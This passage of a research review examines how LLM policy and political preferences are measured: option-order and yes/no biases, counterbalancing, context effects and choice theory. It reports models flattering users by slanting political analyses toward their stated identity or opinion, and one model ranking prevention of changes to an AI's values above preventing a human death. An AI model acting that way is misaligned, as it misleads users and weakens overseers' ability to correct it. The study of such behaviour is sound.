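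Researchers first have to decide which versions of a question are equivalent. Swapping a carbon tax and a wealth tax between "Option A" and "Option B" adds no information, but some small changes of wording do. In experiments with simulated voters, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added the labels "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of the numerical left–right scale, which changed 28.1% of Qwen3 32B's choices in Chile, 22.4% in Brazil and 20.5% in France. In Chile, the pattern of proposals that divided the simulated left from the simulated right had a correlation with the real pattern of about −0.45 without the labels and about 0.4 with them. The model had probably misread the unlabelled scale. If so, the labels corrected a misunderstanding, and the changed answers don't count as a failure of invariance.

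### Option order and option labels

When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the order of the two policy proposals in each question, between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices changed, depending on the country, model and prompt. In France and Brazil, the Gemma and Qwen models favoured option A and the Ministral model favoured option B.

Order matters more when the options are otherwise similar. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which 17 models shopped for products. When the products had the same price or the same rating, order significantly affected the choices of 13 of the models, usually in favour of the product they saw second.

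A model that keeps answering "A" may favour the first position or the letter itself. A researcher can separate the two by printing option B above option A. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which the letter mattered more than the position, and another that found a preference for "A" across 43 models even with the options in random order. The direction of the bias is still disputed, and it can change within a single model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points in an open format, but towards the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes/no question. A correction estimated in one format may therefore increase the bias in another.

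The effect of option order can also depend on how the researcher reads the answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites evidence that when a model's written answer disagrees with its first-token probabilities, the written answer changes less if the options are reordered. Checking both orders is therefore more important in studies that read only the first token, such as the one by Wasson and colleagues.

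### What counterbalancing hides

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking in both orders and averaging the answers. Averaging can make a model that always picks the first option look indifferent (see the first section), and it can also hide weaker tendencies to favor one position. The table shows four hypothetical models that choose between a carbon tax and a wealth tax 100 times in each order.

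| Hypothetical model | Picks the carbon tax when it comes first | Picks the carbon tax when it comes second | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Picks the first option 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |
| Prefers the carbon tax, ignores order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Prefers the carbon tax, favours the first option | 95% | 45% | 70% | 50 points |

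A model that picks the first option 90% of the time gets the same average across both orders as an indifferent model. Reporting each order separately reveals the difference, because the position-biased model chooses a given option 90% of the time when it is listed first and 10% when it is listed second, a gap of 80 points. An indifferent model would rarely show a gap of more than 14 points with 100 trials per order, or more than about 44 points with ten.

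The researcher should also check whether half the gap is larger than the average's distance from 50%. If it is, the majority choice depends on order. In the last row, half the gap is 25 points and the distance is 20. This model picks the wealth tax in most trials when the wealth tax comes first, even though its average of 70% suggests a clear preference for the carbon tax.

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging the two orders by arguing that a model that answers "A" in both may be expressing indifference. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it picked the money both times, and at $1,000 it picked the car both times. They also found that averaging the two orders made utility scales much better at predicting held-out choices.

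The improvement in prediction is weak evidence of indifference, because averaging would also improve the fit if the position bias were a meaningless habit. It would remove an error unrelated to the options. The car example is more convincing because GPT-4o answers by position only when the sum falls between a lower and a higher one at which it chooses by content. But it might still slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and answer "A" in both orders because the preference is too weak to overcome the bias.

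Counterbalancing, or averaging a model's choices over both orders, can hide even a fairly strong preference. Suppose a model would pick the carbon tax with probability p = 73% if order had no effect, which gives log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of 1. Suppose also that being listed first adds 4 to an option's log-odds and being listed second subtracts 4. The model then picks the carbon tax 99.3% of the time when it comes first and 4.7% of the time when it comes second, for an average of only 52%. Averaging the log-odds of 5 and −3 instead gives 1, or 73%. This works only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. It also requires token probabilities or a great many trials, because the log-odds are infinite if every answer is the same.

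Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found real cases of the problem. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, including workplace trade-offs, with 20 trials in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 trials, so each option scored 50%. To measure how decided a model was overall, they took the distance of each dilemma's choice rate from 50%, doubled it and averaged the results. Scores range from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (a unanimous choice on every dilemma). They also counted the dilemmas on which a model mostly chose the same letter in both orders.

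The three lowest-scoring models also repeated the same letter most often. Won and colleagues retested them with other forms of access.

| Model | Measure | Original access | Direct access, no reasoning | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Decidedness | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Same letter in both orders | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Decidedness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
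| | Same letter in both orders | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Decidedness | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Same letter in both orders | 100% | – | 22% |

An indifferent model would repeat its majority letter on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, so the original figure for Sonnet is inconclusive, but those for Opus and DeepSeek are not. With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek went from appearing neutral on almost everything to making fairly decided choices. Won and colleagues don't regard the later answers as the model's true values, and reasoning may have created preferences that the model didn't have before. They argue that a 50% average can't be interpreted until the researcher has ruled out that the model is picking the same letter regardless of which option it labels.

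These results don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' explanation for every model, but they show that it can't be assumed. A researcher could test it by checking which pairs of policies get the same letter in both orders. If a model answers "A" both times only when its other choices rank the two policies close together, indifference is plausible. If it does so for policies ranked far apart, the answers more likely reflect a bias toward the letter.

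Stable answers can also be poor. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), extra training reduced how often option order changed a model's verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's accuracy on fables with a known moral fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it agreed with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, down only slightly from 45.3%.

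### Negation and the pull of "yes"

In questions about a single policy, a model that agrees with "the government should introduce a wealth tax" should disagree with "the government should not introduce a wealth tax". Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, using 239 policy statements from voter questionnaires in seven European countries. They gave six models paraphrased, negated and reversed versions of each statement, swapped the order of the answer labels, and sampled 30 responses per prompt.

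They also asked six students to answer 50 of the statements in all versions. They measured how well the students' and models' answers agreed between versions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers, 0 for chance agreement and close to −1 for complete reversal. On paraphrases, the best model, Llama 2 70B, scored 0.89 and the students 0.90. On negations, where a score near −1 would be ideal, Llama scored −0.36 and the students −0.69. The two smallest models did no better than random answers on the negation tests.

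Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model passed every test. The remaining answers still matched left-leaning parties best, but the researchers considered this reliable only for the two largest models. The tested models are now old, so their failures don't show how current models would perform. The procedure is useful because it checks whether a lean remains after the unstable answers are removed.

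More recent models still have trouble with reversed questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations on 20 moral dilemmas, with about 1.35 million trials in total. Huang reasoned that a "yes" combines a judgement, a word and a position in the prompt, so simply reversing the question can't show which of them caused a change.

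A question about a wealth tax would have four versions in Huang's design. It asks either "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?", and the prompt lists either "yes" or "no" first. For each order, the score is the share of answers that favour the tax under "approve" minus the share that favour it under "oppose". A consistent model scores 0, one that always says yes scores 1, and one that always says no scores −1.

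Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 across the dilemmas when "yes" came first. Huang's breakdown implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, measures a pull towards the word "no". The remaining −0.21 measures a pull towards whichever answer came last, which added to the pull towards "no" when "yes" came first and reduced it when "no" came first. The largest biases in the study were pulls towards a word or position and had almost nothing to do with approval as such.

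Some newer models had a different bias that this test does not detect. GPT-5.6 Luna, again without reasoning, scored only −0.08, which is indistinguishable from 0. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer and where it appeared. With these labels, Luna showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, out of a maximum of 1. The earlier score may have been near 0 because a pull towards affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" cancelled out. Averaging over word order would not have revealed either bias.

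Reasoning reduced some of these effects but didn't remove them all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to 0, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest setting tested. Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls.

The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had almost no preference and disappeared where its preference was strong. A researcher who asks only about policies that a model ranks far apart could therefore find almost no bias, even in a highly susceptible model. Pairwise questions such as "a carbon tax or a wealth tax?" avoid bias toward "yes" or "no", but the position and labels of the options can still affect the answer.

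### Rating scales, neutral answers and free text

Questionnaires usually ask how much someone agrees with a policy, such as a wealth tax, on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model that always picks the first answer can appear to have an ideology. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, if the first answer is "strongly disagree", such a model scores 0 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and +4.36 on the social axis, which is clearly authoritarian.

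Reversing the scale has had very different effects across studies. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), it moved a small model's average survey answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Stance Drift* (2026), it moved an aggregate score only from 0.570 to 0.584. Individual answers can move in opposite directions and cancel out in an aggregate, so the smaller change doesn't show that they were stable.

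*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested models on 19 policy disputes that often divide people within the same political camp, such as how the law should treat sex work and whether to keep nuclear power stations. The five-point scale ran from support for one position to support for the other, so no single answer could endorse both. Nikolaev also reversed the order of the positions. Models often weakly supported whichever position came last, and they rarely declared neutrality. When they did take a stance, they agreed closely with one another.

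Counterbalancing, which averages the answers from both orders, would misrepresent the weak support for whichever option comes last. Suppose a model weakly supports closing nuclear power stations in one order and keeping them in the other. If these answers score +1 and −1, they average 0, the score for indifference, although the model never chose the neutral answer. It could have chosen that answer both times, so the forced scale did not cause this result.

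Position also affects how often a model chooses a neutral answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved an "unknown" option between three positions in questions about social bias. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% of the time in the other two positions. The overall effect was small, but on 7.8% of the questions, moving the option changed whether the model answered or abstained. A researcher who adds "it depends" to a choice between two taxes should therefore also vary where that option appears.

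*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) is the best-known criticism of forced answers. It found that models' answers to the Political Compass test changed with small paraphrases, with how strictly the prompt required a choice, and when models could answer openly. So a model that picks a wealth tax when told to reply with one letter may write a balanced comparison when a user asks about taxes.

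Huang's results are more favourable to forced answers. In part of the study, models described their decision on each dilemma in their own words, and two other models independently classified the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. The positions in these replies had a median correlation of 0.87 with each model's numerical ratings of the same actions. The correlation with its forced answers was equally high once Huang had averaged over the different versions. Carefully balanced forced questions can therefore recover much the same positions as free text. But Huang's free-text prompt also described two courses of action and asked for a decision, so these results don't show what a model would write if nobody asked it to choose.

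### Why models can keep their ranks while answers change

Some studies find that political scores are very stable. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each. To test the effect of phrasing, they gave seven models the same questionnaires with ten different introductions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". On the five axes in their main results, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, and phrasing accounted for less than 2%. In their fuller analysis of nine axes, the one clear exception was an authority axis, where differences between models accounted for 73%.

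This is good evidence that minor rewording of the introduction doesn't explain why one model scores further left than another. The result also doesn't depend on Grok 4.1 Fast, the only one of the seven models to score right of centre economically. Judging by the reported averages and standard deviations, without it, differences between the other six would still account for more than 95% of the variance on the Political Compass's economic axis.

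However, the questions, the answer scale and the order of the answers stayed the same throughout, and each model completed each version only once. A model that always picked the first answer would get the same score under all ten introductions, and the analysis would attribute that score entirely to the model. The result is therefore compatible with the large effects of order and format found in other studies.

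Scores can also be stable because random changes in individual answers largely cancel out. Suppose one model gives the left-wing answer to 80 of 100 questions and another to 60, and a new wording reverses one answer in ten at random. On average, the first model now gives 74 left-wing answers and the second 58. About ten of each model's answers have changed, but the first model will almost certainly still score further left.

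A ranking built from pairwise answers can stay nearly the same even when some of those answers change. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a model that ranked political statements through pairwise comparisons. Reversing the order of the two statements changed about 9% of its answers, whereas repeating identical questions changed only 1.4%, so most of these changes weren't random variation. Yet the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they rephrased the question, added typing errors or replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue".

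Averaging doesn't remove a bias that pushes every answer the same way. If a questionnaire's format added ten left-wing answers to every model's total, the models would keep their ranks, but a model that would otherwise give 45 left-wing answers out of 100 would give 55 and appear left of centre. Stable ranks are therefore much stronger evidence of which model is further left than of whether either model is left-wing.

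### How people respond to the same changes

People's answers also change with the wording and order of questions. In a 1948 American survey, just over a third of respondents said the country should admit communist reporters from abroad. When the same question followed one about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, nearly three quarters said yes. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people don't have ready-made opinions on most issues, but answer from whatever considerations the wording and order of the questions help bring to mind.

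On this theory, an unstable answer doesn't prove that a person has no attitude, because the person may see good reasons on both sides. The same may be true of a model that changes its choice between a carbon tax and a wealth tax. But the earlier question in the 1948 survey gave people a reason to reconsider, that the two countries should treat each other's reporters equally, while swapping two options gives no such reason. Even so, survey research has found that people tend to favour the first option when they read a list and the last when they hear it, according to *GYROval*.

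Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models than in people. Several comparisons suggest they sometimes are. In Ceron and colleagues' study, students were far from perfect on negated statements but did much better than the models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes order effects as nearly automatic in some models but usually modest in people. Huang cites a 2025 experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models gave the same yes-or-no answer to a question and its opposite far more often than human framing effects would predict.

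Order effects of the same size would have different consequences in surveys and in chatbots. Survey researchers usually want the average opinion of a population, so they can show each order to half the respondents and combine the results. Someone who asks a chatbot to choose between two taxes sees only one order. If the model picks whichever tax comes first 90% of the time, averaging over both orders gives 50% for each tax, but that person has a 90% chance of getting the tax listed first.

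## When the task or the person asking changes the choice

Swapping the order in which a question lists a carbon tax and a wealth tax gives a model no reason to change its answer, but a change of task might. A model that recommends the carbon tax for a briefing on climate and the wealth tax for a briefing on inequality has not contradicted itself, because the briefings have different aims. It is less clear whether a model contradicts itself if it picks the carbon tax when drafting a news article and the wealth tax when drafting a Reddit post, or if it picks whichever tax the user's party supports.

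### Why consistency depends on the aim

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest finds a single apple in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because taking the last apple would be rude. If the basket holds two apples, the guest takes one. The guest has turned down an apple in the first case and chosen that same apple in the second, when taking nothing was still possible. These choices violate the weak axiom and the contraction condition, but they follow from ordinary good manners.

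In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The extra option changes the choice between tea and staying at home because it reveals something about the host. Similarly, a model asked about a carbon tax, a wealth tax and the confiscation of all savings may infer from the list that the user is writing satire. Some of the failures on longer menus that Upadhyay found in film recommendations could also be reasonable, since an added film may hint at the user's taste.

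Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that consistency can still be tested despite Sen's objection, once someone has stated the norm. The researcher lists the options that the norm forbids on each menu, then checks whether one preference relation explains the choices among the remaining options. The dinner guest's choices pass this test if the last apple is listed as forbidden.

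The method accepts any norm that leaves at least one option on every menu. A researcher who writes the norm after seeing the answers could therefore forbid every option the model didn't pick, and no answer could count as inconsistent. For a language model, the norm should come from the prompt or the developer's published guidelines, not from the answers under test.

### Frames and reasons

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice problem as a set of options A together with a frame f. They use "frame" more narrowly than the earlier sections did, for something that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. In their contrasting example, a matchmaker picks a man for a particular woman. The woman is not a frame, because which man is suitable depends on who she is. By the same reasoning, option order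 is a frame, but the subject of a policy briefing is not.

When it is less obvious whether a feature belongs to the option or to the act of choice, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses the car, so it belongs to the option. The moment of choosing and the way someone presents the cars belong to the act of choice, and Bernheim and Rangel call such features ancillary conditions.

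A carbon tax would have the same effect on emissions and prices whether a model picked it for a news article or a Reddit post. So if the question is which policy would be better for the country, the writing task is just a frame and shouldn't change the answer, though it is relevant if the question is which policy would make a better article. If the prompt is only "choose one for this article", it could mean either question, and a researcher can't tell from a changed answer which one the model was answering.

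Political vocabulary is also hard to classify. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested terms associated with one side of a dispute and questions with a built-in political assumption. Both moved models' answers toward that side, and the terms sometimes reversed a model's position. All seven models in the main analysis responded to the built-in assumptions. A true and relevant assumption can be a reason to answer differently, whereas a loaded synonym adds at most a hint about the user's politics.

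### The ranking that survives every setting

Bernheim and Rangel count x as unambiguously chosen over y only if the chooser never picks y when x is available, whatever the other options and ancillary conditions. They designed this rule to judge what benefits people who choose inconsistently, but it can also describe a model's answers without any claim about the model's welfare.

Suppose a researcher asks about the four policies in three settings, and the majority answers in each setting form an ordering:

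- bare question: carbon tax, wealth tax, school vouchers, border enforcement
- news article: carbon tax, school vouchers, wealth tax, border enforcement
- Reddit post: wealth tax, carbon tax, border enforcement, school vouchers

| Pair | Bare question | News article | Reddit post | Winner in every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax against wealth tax | Carbon tax | Carbon tax | Wealth tax | – |
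| Carbon tax against vouchers | Carbon tax | Carbon tax | Carbon tax | Carbon tax |
| Carbon tax against border enforcement | Carbon tax | Carbon tax | Carbon tax | Carbon tax |
| Wealth tax against vouchers | Wealth tax | Vouchers | Wealth tax | – |
| Wealth tax against border enforcement | Wealth tax | Wealth tax | Wealth tax | Wealth tax |
| Vouchers against border enforcement | Vouchers | Vouchers | Border enforcement | – |

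The shared ranking puts the carbon tax above vouchers and border enforcement, and the wealth tax above border enforcement. It is consistent but incomplete, because it leaves the other three pairs unranked. Five of the 24 possible orderings agree with it.

Averaging the answers across settings would hide that the model's choice depends on the setting for half of the pairs. If the margins are similar in each setting, the pooled majorities reproduce the ordering from the bare question, so the result would look like one complete ranking.

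The shared ranking in this example is transitive, and so has no cycles, because each setting has its own ordering. If x beats y and y beats z in every setting, each ordering must also put x above z. If only one setting were free of cycles, the shared ranking would still have no cycles, because any cycle in it would have to appear in every setting. The shared ranking might not be transitive in that case, though.

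Bernheim and Rangel prove that unambiguous choices cannot form a cycle. Their proof assumes that the data cover every finite menu and that the chooser always picks something, but it does not assume an ordering in any setting. Suppose the carbon tax were unambiguously chosen over the wealth tax, the wealth tax over vouchers, and vouchers over the carbon tax. The model could then pick nothing from a list of all three, because each option would be ruled out by another. This contradicts the assumption that the model always picks something, so the cycle is impossible.

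This guarantee doesn't hold for pairwise tests, which leave out menus of more than two options. Bernheim and Rangel describe a chooser who picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a from all three. The pairwise choices form a cycle, but the choice from all three breaks it, because the chooser no longer picks c over a whenever both are available. A researcher who finds the same cycle in every setting should therefore also ask the model to choose from all three policies.

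The shared ranking can leave out useful information. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. The two rankings are exact opposites, so they don't agree on any pair of options, yet the person never picks the middle option from a list of three. A model with opposite rankings for two audiences would have no shared ranking, even if it never ranked the wealth tax first for either audience. The researcher should therefore also report the ranking for each setting.

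"Never" is also too strict for answers that vary at random. Suppose a model picks the carbon tax over the wealth tax 55% of the time in all three settings. With 100 trials per setting, there is about a 45% chance that the carbon tax will fail to win a majority in at least one of them. The pair would then drop out of the shared ranking, even though the setting has no effect. A researcher can avoid this by calling a pair contested only when the reversal is larger than sampling error would explain.

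The choice of settings matters too, since adding one can remove preferences from the shared ranking but never add any. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to exclude settings that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but want them to state and justify the exclusions.

### Five models and five writing contexts

Trhlik and colleagues measured how a writing task affects models' choices, using over 1.2 million pairwise decisions by five models. The options were countries and outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money, not party politics. Each question appeared either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. For the writing versions, the researchers named the task in a line before the question and added a line after the options telling the model to reason within that context. They never told the model to play a different person.

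In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have standard indicators. For each model and trait, the researchers compared each pair of the five contexts, making 300 comparisons in all. They counted only decisions that stayed the same when they reversed the order of the options, which happened in about 80% of trials.

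The context significantly changed the countries' results in 37% of the cells, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the other two traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with 33 significant cells out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

The researchers ran two further tests on Llama 3.3 70B to check that this wasn't ordinary prompt variation. Paraphrasing the prompts produced significant differences in 3 of 30 cells, and changing the temperature produced them in 8 of 150. Changing the writing context produced them in 22 of 60 cells for the same model. The paraphrase result is imprecise, as it is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 27%, but the context effect still appears to be larger.

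Many of the shifts followed a regional pattern. Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked Global South countries higher when writing a vlog script and Global North countries higher when answering the bare question. On matters of taste, the gap in average rank between the two groups changed by 1.9 positions across contexts. A researcher who used only the bare question would therefore overestimate how much these models generally favour the Global North.

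Trhlik and colleagues argue that context matters most where answers have little objective basis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't fit this account well. Its answers differed significantly in 14 of 20 cells on democracy and life expectancy, but in 19 of 40 on matters of taste. A context that changes which country a model says has the longer life expectancy may have changed how carefully the model recalls facts, but it hasn't revealed different values. Context could affect answers about how much a wealth tax would raise in the same way.

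The second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each context and fitted a separate Thurstone scale to each set of answers. The rankings stayed broadly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes about human life and animals moved more than world events such as nuclear war, which are so extreme that their rank is hard to change.

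Distances on the scale were less stable than ranks. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and treated the ratio of two utilities as an exchange rate. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. Each model's median result ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average of 2.47 across the models. If a model valued one outcome twice as much as another in one context, a 2.47-fold change could lead it to value that outcome almost five times as much in a different context.

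Some of that factor comes from sampling error, because the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. Random errors of about 20% in each exchange rate would produce a typical factor of about 1.6 even if context had no effect. Ratios also become erratic when the second outcome is worth about as much as "no change", because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The average shift between two contexts, a less extreme measure, was 1.55.

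The ranks are more direct evidence. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for no region in the news, Reddit and bare-question contexts.

If a model's choices between policies follow the same pattern as its choices between these outcomes, it would keep ranking a larger child tax credit above a total ban on abortion in most contexts, but might reverse its choice between a carbon tax and a wealth tax. This is an extrapolation. Political choices could be more sensitive to context than the choice between money and nuclear war, or less sensitive if developers have trained models to answer political questions cautiously.

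### Stated identity and stated opinion

A model may also change its answer based on information about the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to move toward a user's views, can be a reaction to what the user says or to what the model infers from the user's background. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 US policy dilemmas and built a short, balanced news item around each. Thirteen models then commented on the items in up to 200 words.

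In some prompts, Fu and colleagues described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups identified by the Pew Research Center. Others included a first-person opinion but no identity, and the rest included both or neither. Three models, two of which were also among the 13 under test, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Fu and colleagues compared these scores with those for the same news item when the prompt contained no information about the user.

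A group label moved all 13 models toward the group's politics, although the user had expressed no view. Most models also moved toward a stated opinion, but models that moved more in response to one signal tended to move less in response to the other. The rank correlation was −0.76, which is imprecise with only 13 models but clearly negative.

Kimi K2.5 was an extreme case, with a gap of 15.8 points between its responses to right-wing and left-wing identities. When users stated an opinion without an identity, its answers moved slightly away from that opinion, for a gap of −5.2 points. Llama 3.3 70B's gap was larger for opinion (10.3 points) than for identity (4.6). A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's strong response to identity.

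The user's political identity and expressed opinion together moved each model about as far as the stronger of the two did alone. When they conflicted, models sometimes moved toward the user's identity. For example, when a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both moved almost seven points to the right.

These shifts are probably larger than those in ordinary conversations. The prompt told the model it was writing an analysis for a user with the given background, and the background described an entire political group. A model could reasonably take that as a request to tailor the analysis. The scores are also approximate. In a check of 100 comments written with both signals present, human ratings correlated at 0.63 with the judges' average.

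Sycophancy doesn't explain every difference between users. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued with four models in nearly 150,000 controlled conversations. The models endorsed the arguments of left-leaning users more often, even when left-leaning and right-leaning users defended the same position. If the models had only been accommodating whoever was speaking, they should have endorsed both groups' arguments equally often.

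Part of the difference may come from the arguments, because the users took the same position but gave different reasons for it. In one example, a left-leaning user opposes a tax increase because it would burden workers, and a right-leaning user opposes it as state overreach. A model might find the first argument more convincing regardless of who makes it. Training also matters. Elbouanani and colleagues could largely erase or reverse the pattern by fine-tuning models on different political texts.

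### Personalisation in real ChatGPT accounts

In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) looked for the same effect in the real accounts of 160 US users. The participants were in five states with competitive Senate races, and the audit took place in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent the same questions through each participant's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

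Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, so any personalisation had to come from earlier conversations. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer from −3 to +3 without knowing whether memory was on. The researchers asked twice in each condition, which let them compare the effect of memory with ordinary variation between answers.

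With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources. CITP calls these results preliminary.

If the figures hold, the effect is real but small. It implies a gap of less than 0.2 points between the answers that Democrats and Republicans received, about 3% of the width of the scale. In Fu and colleagues' study, even the model least sensitive to identity had a gap of 4 points on a scale 20 points wide. The tasks and models differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the audit's gap may be smaller because ordinary chat histories probably contain weaker political cues than a written profile, and because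 many of the audit's questions asked for facts instead of an opinion.

Neither study used pairwise choices. Pairwise tests usually record the model's answers when it has no information about the user. A researcher could repeat all six policy pairs with several user profiles and keep only the preferences that hold for every profile.

### Stances that hold under counterargument

Other experiments put models under direct pressure and found that many of their positions were stable. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) asked 12 models for their views on 19 economic statements from the Political Compass. It then presented each statement again, once with a supporting argument and once with a counterargument. A position counted as stable if the model stayed on the same side.

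| | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable left position | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable left position | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Stable right position | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable right position | 17.1% | 21.1% |

Left-leaning models kept 48% of their positions, and right-leaning models kept 58%. Three of the right-leaning models were versions the researchers had trained to lean right. The stable positions also rarely reversed when the prompt told the model to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. Further training toward the right changed unstable positions more often than stable left-wing ones.

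Kabir and colleagues also generated 20 answers to each statement with no argument in the prompt. In most models, these answers tended to differ more in meaning when the model's position later proved unstable. A pairwise test might likewise identify fragile preferences in advance, since a 55–45 split takes a smaller shift to reverse than a 95–5 split.

The test may underestimate how stable the models' answers are. Each counterargument began by negating the original statement, so a model that agrees with any statement it is given would appear to have changed its answer in response to the argument. The models were also small or old, so the percentages are limited evidence about current systems.

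*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) included newer models such as GPT-5 and found a similar rate. The researchers asked nine models for their positions on 24 mostly geopolitical issues, then added an opposing argument, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question or, where it applied, translated it. The model's position never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%).

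Grok 3 mini changed its position on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Some stability was easy, since the list included questions such as whether women should have the same rights as men. Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. The language suggests where the user comes from, though it adds no argument.

These results are compatible with the evidence of sycophancy because the studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues measured how far a text moved, while the stress tests recorded only whether the model changed sides. A model that moves from strong to mild support for a wealth tax would register a change in Fu and colleagues' measure but not in the stress tests. Similarly, the probability that a model chooses a wealth tax over vouchers could fall from 0.95 to 0.60, and the model would still rank the wealth tax higher.

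### Are preferences indexed by context still preferences?

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a language model has a "context-indexed family of stances" instead of one fixed system. There is a good case for calling these stances preferences, because a preference in the as-if sense is a regularity in choices. If one ordering predicts a model's answers when it writes news articles and another predicts them when it writes Reddit posts, each describes a regularity that further questions could disprove. The adviser in the earlier example picks a different meeting place each day but consistently prefers the nearest one. The shift toward the Global South in all five models' vlog scripts is also too regular to be random error.

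Bernheim and Rangel's theory allows each setting to have its own ordering. They prove that if each does, and all settings cover the same menus, the unambiguous choices are exactly those on which all the orderings agree. The shared ranking is like the result of a unanimous vote among separate decision-makers, one for each setting, though the proof doesn't assume that these decision-makers exist.

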